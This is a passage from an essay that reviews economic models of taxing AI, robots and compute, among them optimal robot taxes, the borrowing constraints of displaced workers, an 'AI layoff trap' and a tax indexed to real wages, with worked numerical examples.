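Albrecht argues that the right tax on computing might even be negative. If chip makers learn by producing, other companies may benefit from what they learn without paying for it. Businesses that find new uses for AI also help the companies that build it, and vice versa. Economists usually recommend subsidizing activities that benefit outsiders in this way. Albrecht does not propose a subsidy, because he distrusts such arguments and doubts that anyone knows how to design one. He argues that a general appeal to side effects could justify a subsidy as well as a tax.

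He also notes that the loss from a tax grows with the square of its rate, so a small tax does only modest harm. Suppose firms spend $100 billion a year on AI services and reduce their use by 1 percent for every 1 percent rise in price. A 10 percent tax would prevent about $10 billion of use. That use would have been worth between 0 and 10 percent more than it cost, or about 5 percent on average, so the loss would be about $500 million a year. Doubling the tax to 20 percent would quadruple the loss to about $2 billion.

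At the average wage premium of 35 percent, a $50,000 job pays about $13,000 more than the worker's time is worth elsewhere. By this rough measure, the 10 percent tax would break even if it preserved about 38,000 such jobs at any one time. If AI costs halve every year, the tax would delay each replacement by 50 days, so firms would have to be automating about 280,000 of these jobs a year for the tax to preserve that many.

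That number is not absurd. At the call center's price of $30,000 a year per replaced worker, $100 billion would pay to replace 3.3 million people. But much AI spending replaces nobody, only jobs that have so far been too expensive to automate would count, and office jobs probably have smaller premiums than average. The estimate also leaves out any harm to innovation, which could easily exceed the $500 million.

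### When the government cannot compensate the losers

If automation makes a country richer, the government could compensate the people who lose instead of slowing automation down. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) analyzes this for an economy with two groups, workers who compete with AI and workers whom it helps. Suppose each group has ten people who earn $50,000. AI raises pay to $80,000 in one group and lowers it to $40,000 in the other, so total pay rises from $1 million to $1.2 million. A tax of $10,000 on each winner could bring the losers back to $50,000 and still leave each winner $20,000 ahead.

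A tax office can see what people earn but not whether AI helped or hurt them. Guerreiro and colleagues base their case for a robot tax on this limitation. In their model, robots do the work of people in routine occupations and make people in other occupations more productive. The government wants to help routine workers but must apply the same income tax schedule to everyone.

Suppose a machine operator earns $25 an hour and works 1,600 hours a year, making $40,000. If the government supports people with that income, an engineer who earns $100 an hour could work only 400 hours, report the same $40,000 and collect the same support. To prevent this, the government has to be less generous to operators than it would like. A robot tax raises demand for operators and lowers demand for engineers. If their wages change to $27 and $90, the operator makes $43,200, and the engineer would have to work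 480 hours to match that. Engineers then have less reason to cut their hours to get the support, so the government can do more for operators. However, the tax also leads firms to use fewer robots than would be efficient.

Guerreiro and colleagues fit their model to the US economy. In the model, the best tax on robots is 7 percent in the first decade, 3 percent in the second, 1 percent in the third and zero after that. The tax phases out as older workers, who chose routine occupations before the robots arrived, retire. Younger workers can still choose what to learn, and generous support for routine work would discourage them from learning something else. Automation raises total tax revenue in this model, so the tax is not needed for Gates's aim of replacing lost taxes on wages.

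The model's case for a temporary tax depends on two assumptions. The government has to commit itself in advance, because each later government would gain by taxing robots again to help the routine workers of its own day. The tax also falls to zero only because newcomers can train for work that robots do not do. In earlier research by Slavík and Yazici, which Guerreiro and colleagues discuss, workers cannot change their skills and technology does not advance, and the best tax on equipment starts high and keeps rising indefinitely. If AI can eventually do most of the jobs that a young person might train for, the assumption that workers cannot change their skills may be more realistic.

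Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning reach a similar result with fewer assumptions. Guerreiro and colleagues report that Costinot and Werning's model includes a range of workers, and that the best tax depends on a few quantities researchers can estimate. The estimates imply a small tax on robots, and under certain conditions the tax falls as automation progresses. In Guerreiro and colleagues' own model, the decline depends on retirement, but Costinot and Werning's model has no time dimension, so the tax falls for a different reason.

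*Optimal Taxation in the Automation Era* (2026), also based on the US economy, finds that the best robot tax is zero under its main assumptions, even though automation displaces unskilled workers. But this is the best tax in the long run, after the economy has adjusted. Guerreiro and colleagues would also no longer tax robots by then, so the two results conflict less than they seem to. In September 2026, Kleven and Zidar published *Automation and Optimal Taxation*, a theoretical paper that, like Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo's, treats production as a set of tasks.

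These models give little support to a tax on compute. A robot in Guerreiro and colleagues' model only does tasks that a routine worker would otherwise do, so a tax on robots is a tax on automated tasks, whereas a tax on chips would also fall on other uses. Real robot taxes have also been narrower than a tax on computing. South Korea's so-called robot tax reduced a tax credit for investment in automation, which is closer to ending bonus depreciation than to taxing tokens. Faivre and Cen cite research suggesting that the Korean policy could be a cost-effective way to create jobs.

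### When AI lowers the pay of office workers

AI and factory robots threaten different workers. In *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) divide workers into cognitive and manual, and assume that AI always lowers the pay of cognitive workers relative to manual workers. Traditional machinery has the opposite effect.

As long as cognitive workers earn more than manual workers, the government wants to redistribute toward manual workers without tempting cognitive workers to cut their hours and claim the same support. AI helps by narrowing the pay gap, so the best policy is to subsidize AI and tax traditional machinery. If AI becomes so good at cognitive work that cognitive workers earn less than manual workers, the government wants to help cognitive workers instead. AI then widens the pay gap, so the best policy is to tax AI and subsidize machinery.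 A universal basic income would not change either result.

Growiec and colleagues describe the turning point as the moment when cognitive workers start to consider manual jobs. This is an interpretation of the mathematics, since nobody in the model can change occupation. The model also gives no tax rate and does not distinguish AI that replaces an accountant from AI that helps one.

Of the models discussed here, this one comes closest to justifying a tax on the stock of AI equipment. But today it supports a subsidy instead, because cognitive work still generally pays better than manual work in the United States. After the turning point, the tax should last as long as AI keeps cognitive workers in the weaker position, which could be permanently.

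### Displaced workers who cannot borrow

The arguments so far depend on a government that wants to redistribute income. Beraja and Zorzi (2022), in *Inefficient Automation*, find that automation can be too fast even if the government does not. Displaced workers need time to retrain or find another job, and most cannot borrow much against the income they expect to earn later. Firms automate without considering that this lowers these workers' incomes when they are least able to borrow.

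Suppose automating a job costs the displaced worker $20,000 this year but makes the same worker $25,000 better off ten years from now. At an interest rate of 2 percent, the later gain is worth about $20,500 today, so a worker who could borrow at that rate would come out slightly ahead. A worker who cannot borrow has to cut spending on food and housing now. If that worker's need for money now amounts to discounting the future at 10 percent a year, the later gain is worth only about $9,600 today. The firm uses something like the 2 percent rate when it decides whether to automate. Slowing automation delays part of the loss until the worker can cope with it better.

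Beraja and Zorzi fit a larger version of their model to the decline of routine jobs in the United States since the 1970s. They conclude that the government should tax automation enough to halve its pace. Beraja, an economist at MIT, compared the benefit to workers to a permanent 4 percent increase in consumption. For a household that spends $50,000 a year, that is $2,000, compared with $45 from the automation tax in Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo's model. The estimates probably differ because Beraja and Zorzi count how people fare while the economy adjusts.

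The tax would end after about 40 years, when displaced workers have found other jobs or retired. Zorzi suggested using the revenue for retraining or compensation, though that idea goes beyond the study.

Governments could also help displaced workers directly, with loans, unemployment benefits or insurance against lower wages, and there would be no need to slow automation if this solved the problem. But Beraja and Zorzi find that slowing automation would bring important gains even with generous social insurance, which makes theirs the strongest general argument for the fourth premise. They assume, probably correctly, that the government lacks the tools to solve the borrowing problem completely.

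The argument is harder to apply to a compute tax because the tax in the model falls only on automation, while a compute tax would also fall on other uses of computing. A compute tax would also have to keep rising to halve the pace of automation. If AI costs halve every year and compute is half of the cost before tax, the rate would have to reach 200 percent after two years and 600 percent after four.

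Past automation may also be a poor guide to how much delay would help. A file clerk who lost a job in 1985 could retrain for office work that computers could not yet do. If AI is likely to take over a worker's next occupation too, extra time to retrain helps less, and the worker needs income.

### The AI layoff trap

Firms might also harm one another by automating. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) starts from the fact that workers are also customers. A firm that replaces its staff keeps all the savings, but every firm that sells to those workers loses some of their spending. In an industry of ten equal firms, each bears only a tenth of the lost demand it causes.

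Their model uses four main symbols. The values below are for illustration, with amounts given per dollar of the wage for a task.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| s | What a firm saves by giving a task to AI, before the cost of fitting AI into its work | 0.6 |
| ℓ | Spending that the industry loses when a firm automates a task | 0.4 |
| N | Number of competing firms | 10 |
| k | How quickly the cost of fitting in AI rises as a firm automates more tasks | 1 |

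Firms automate the easiest tasks first. With k at 1, the task that brings a firm to 20 percent automation costs 20 cents to fit in, and the one that brings it to 56 percent costs 56 cents. A firm looks at its saving of 60 cents, subtracts its own share of the lost demand, 4 cents, and keeps automating until the next task costs more than 56 cents to fit in. If the ten firms decided together, they would subtract the full 40 cents and stop at 20 percent. In symbols:

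share that firms automate = (s − ℓ/N)/k = (0.6 − 0.04)/1 = 56%

share that is best for the firms jointly = (s − ℓ)/k = (0.6 − 0.4)/1 = 20%

tax per automated task that closes the gap = ℓ × (1 − 1/N) = 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36

The tax charges each firm for the nine-tenths of the lost demand that falls on its rivals. Foreseeing the problem does not help firms avoid it, as the next table shows for a firm that starts with a payroll of $10 million. The last column shows the change in the firm's yearly profit compared with an industry in which nobody automates.

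| | This firm automates | Its nine rivals automate | Change in its profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All firms hold back | 20% | 20% | +$200,000 |
| Only this firm breaks the agreement | 56% | 20% | +$848,000 |
| No firm holds back | 56% | 56% | −$448,000 |
| Only this firm holds back | 20% | 56% | −$1,096,000 |

Each of the ten firms earns more by automating 56 percent of its tasks, whatever the others do. But when all ten do so, each makes less profit than before AI arrived. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that a tax on profits would not help, because it takes the same share of profit however much a firm automates. A universal basic income would not change how much firms choose to automate either. Better AI can make the problem worse, because a firm that produces more per task expects to win customers from its rivals, but those gains cancel out when every firm does the same.

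Even the right tax would make the firms better off only if the government returned the money to them. At 20 percent automation, each firm would pay $720,000 in tax. Without a rebate, and before anyone spends the revenue, its profit would be $520,000 lower than before AI, a slightly bigger loss than in the trap without the tax.

A tax on AI services would work too, but only because every use of AI in the model replaces a worker. With s at 0.6, the AI service costs 40 cents for each dollar of wages, so a charge of 36 cents is a 90 percent tax on the service. If compute makes up half the cost of the service, the tax on compute would have to be 180 percent. If AI also has other uses, the argument supports a tax on automated tasks, as Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas recommend. They suggest that tax authorities could use payroll records and audits of firms' purchases to estimate how much firms automate.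 The tax could shrink as displaced workers find new jobs.

The argument is weakest on the size of the lost demand. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas calculate ℓ from the wage, the share of their income that workers spend on the industry's products, and the share of lost pay that new jobs or benefits do not replace. ℓ would be 0.4 if workers spent half of their income on the industry's products and replaced only a fifth of their lost pay. But if displaced workers lose 15 percent of their pay, the midpoint of the estimates mentioned earlier, ℓ is only 0.075. Firms would then automate 59 percent of tasks, while the share that would be best for them jointly is 52.5 percent, and the right tax would be less than 7 cents. Long spells of unemployment would raise ℓ and the right tax, so the trap is most serious if AI displaces people much faster than they can find work.

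It is also unclear how much of the lost demand is a loss to society. In the basic model, firms always sell everything they produce, and weaker demand only lowers the price. Customers gain what firms lose through lower prices, but the calculation counts only profits and wages. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge this omission when they discuss more productive AI. There is reason to be suspicious of the joint best of 20 percent as a benchmark, because a monopolist would choose it too, and monopolists usually prefer higher prices than are good for their customers.

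Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that looking at a single industry understates the danger, since layoffs elsewhere also reduce demand. That is true if total spending in the economy falls. But owners spend or invest their higher profits, and a central bank can respond to a general shortage of demand by cutting interest rates. If the trap they describe were already operating, profits would be falling in competitive industries that had laid off many people. They say that too few workers have been displaced so far for this to show, and they present their work as identifying a vulnerability rather than a current crisis.

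### A tax that follows wages

In the same model, the best tax turns into a subsidy if displaced workers move to better-paid jobs, because automation then increases demand. So the right policy depends on whether AI will mostly replace workers or mostly make them more valuable, which nobody knows yet. In *AI Deceleration (or Acceleration) by Taxation*, Choi and Connell extend a leading model of automation and find that an AI tax designed for AI that replaces labor causes large losses if AI complements labor instead. A policy designed for AI that complements labor does equally badly if AI replaces it.

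They propose that the government tax automation when real wages (wages adjusted for inflation) fall and subsidize it when real wages rise, rather than set a fixed rate. Of the policies they compare, only this one improves welfare in both worlds. Suppose the tax rises by 5 percentage points for every 1 percent fall in real wages. After a 2 percent fall, the call center described earlier would pay a 10 percent tax on its $300,000 AI bill, or $30,000. After a 2 percent rise, it would receive a $30,000 subsidy.

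A rule like this could appeal both to people who think AI will raise wages, and so expect a subsidy, and to people who fear it will lower them, and so expect a tax. Casar's bill has a one-sided version, since its rates rise with unemployment but never turn into a subsidy.

Under Choi and Connell's plan, the government would first equalize the tax treatment of labor and capital, much as Johnson and Acemoglu proposed in 2023, and then add a national sales tax on AI use. An independent body would adjust the rate according to real wages or to unemployment caused by AI. The plan is the clearest support in the literature for taxing the use of compute. The tax would have no fixed end date, but it would disappear or turn into a subsidy if wages recovered.

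The rule would be hard to apply because wages change for many reasons. Real wages fell in 2021 and 2022 because of inflation, and a simple version of the rule would have taxed AI in response. In the spring of 2020, average hourly pay in the United States jumped because so many low-paid workers lost their jobs and dropped out of the average. The same rule would have subsidized automation during mass unemployment. Basing the rate only on unemployment caused by AI would avoid such mistakes, but economists still disagree about how much of the recent fall in young people's employment is due to AI. The independent body would have to settle that question every time it set the rate, under scrutiny from AI companies and unions.
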